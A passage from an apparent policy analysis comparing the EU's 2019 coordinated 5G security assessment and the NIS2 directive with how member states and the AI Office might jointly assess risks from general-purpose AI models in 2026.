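A different group of member states had joined the Commission in signing the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September. The first signatories listed in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) include leaders from Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. France was not among them, and ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that it may have preferred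 to launch its own text. Only Finland and the Netherlands were among the first signatories of both texts, and 18 member states were first signatories of neither.

The 18 governments that didn't sign did not necessarily object to the content. They may have held back because of diplomatic rivalry or timing rather than a different view of the risk. Both texts stayed open for signature, and leaders from more than 30 countries had joined the September call by the time ERR News published *Estonian PM*.

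### How the EU assessed 5G networks together

The Union faced a similar problem in 2019, when member states disagreed about whether Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE should supply equipment for 5G mobile networks. The United States was pressing its allies to exclude those companies, but some European operators already depended on them. National security was the responsibility of each member state then too, so the Commission couldn't decide for them.

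It organised a joint assessment in four steps:

1. In March 2019, the Commission recommended that every member state assess the risks to its own 5G networks by the end of June, covering technical weaknesses as well as other factors, such as a foreign government's influence over a supplier.
2. The member states sent their results to the Commission and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
3. In October, a group of national cybersecurity authorities, the Commission and ENISA published a merged report. It identified the most sensitive parts of a network, the likely attackers and nine risk scenarios.
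4. In January 2020, the same group agreed on a toolbox of eight strategic and eleven technical measures, and linked them to the scenarios.

One scenario described a hostile state pressuring a supplier under its jurisdiction to gain access to a network. Another described a massive network failure after a power cut. Governments with different fears could work from the same list of scenarios. A country worried about China could concentrate on interference, while one with an unreliable grid could concentrate on power supply. The merged report did not name any country or company, which probably made it easier for everyone to sign.

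The EU's 5G security toolbox recommended restricting high-risk suppliers and excluding them from key parts of the network where necessary, but each government decided which suppliers were high-risk and how quickly to act. Sweden banned Huawei and ZTE equipment from its 5G networks in October 2020, with removal due by 2025. Germany reached an agreement with its operators only in July 2024, giving them until the end of 2026 to remove Chinese components from the core network. In June 2023, the Commission called Huawei and ZTE a materially higher risk than other suppliers. By then, 24 member states had adopted or were preparing laws that let them restrict suppliers, and ten had used such powers.

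Member states agreed on the scenarios in about seven months but took years to act on them, because that meant paying to replace equipment and upsetting a trading partner. In January 2026, the Commission proposed binding rules on high-risk suppliers in a revised Cybersecurity Act.

### The assessments in the NIS2 directive

NIS2, the Union's general cybersecurity directive of 2022, made this experiment a permanent procedure. Article 22 allows the same group of national authorities, together with the Commission and ENISA, to carry out coordinated risk assessments of critical supply chains for digital products and services. The Commission chooses which supply chains they may examine. Companies covered by the directive have to take the results into account when they choose security measures, so a coordinated assessment now has some legal effect.

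Article 18 requires ENISA to report every two years on the state of cybersecurity, including a risk assessment for the whole Union. Its first report, in December 2024, rated the threat level as "substantial", a word governments can agree on much more easily than a probability.

NIS2 doesn't oblige governments to share information if disclosure would harm their essential security interests. Implementation has also been uneven. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and the following month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of them for failing to do so fully.

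### What carries over to models from outside the EU

The 5G assessment was also about foreign technology, but the authorities had far more control over it.

| | 5G networks, 2019 | General-purpose AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the authorities examine | Equipment in national networks | A model that often runs on servers abroad |
| Who can demand information | National authorities, from operators | The Commission, from providers |
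| What varies between countries | The networks, their suppliers and their defences | Mainly how people use the model and how well they can withstand misuse |
| Who can restrict the technology | Each member state | The Commission, for the whole Union |
| European alternatives | Ericsson and Nokia, both global leaders | Few, with Mistral behind its American and Chinese rivals |

The AI Office can test a model's ability to attack software once, with access that no national authority can demand, so 27 governments would gain little by each repeating the test. National assessments are more useful for estimating how much damage an attack would do, for example by finding out how many hospitals run the vulnerable software and how quickly they could recover. A model may also manipulate people better in one language than in another, so national experts could help design tests for manipulation.

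The Office could therefore send every government the same hospital scenario and the same estimate of how much the model helps an attacker. Each government would fill in its own exposure and expected losses, and could mark any figures it refuses to share. A merged report would show whether two countries' assessments differed because they disagreed about the model or because their hospitals were different. Governments could also give ranges to avoid revealing exactly which hospitals were weakest.

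Member states applied the EU's 5G toolbox unevenly, which weakened it. Central enforcement avoids part of that problem, because a Commission decision to restrict a model applies in Sweden and Germany on the same day. But the Commission can't install backups in hospitals, and that work would probably proceed as unevenly as the removal of Chinese equipment from 5G networks did.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. The 5G process took ten months from the first recommendation to the toolbox, and it dealt with equipment that operators keep for years. An AI provider may release several new models in ten months. Shared scenarios and national figures on hospital defences would stay useful for longer than an assessment of one model, so governments could prepare them in advance and let the AI Office add new test results as they arrive.

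The Union also depends on access to models, which a foreign government or a provider can cut off. In June 2026, the US government barred all foreign countries from Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). If a provider withdrew a model from the EU market, the AI Office would lose most of its leverage, but a criminal elsewhere could still use the model against a European hospital. Finland and Estonia want Europe to have its own evaluation team, but that team would still need access to the models.

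Dependence is a risk in its own right, and governments counted it in the 5G assessment. It probably isn't a systemic risk under the AI Act, because it comes from a foreign government's decision rather than from what the model can do. The coordinated assessments under NIS2 suit it better, since they can consider a supplier's political environment. Two governments may both ask for an assessment of "AI risk" but need different procedures, if one worries most about losing access to American models and the other about what those models can do.
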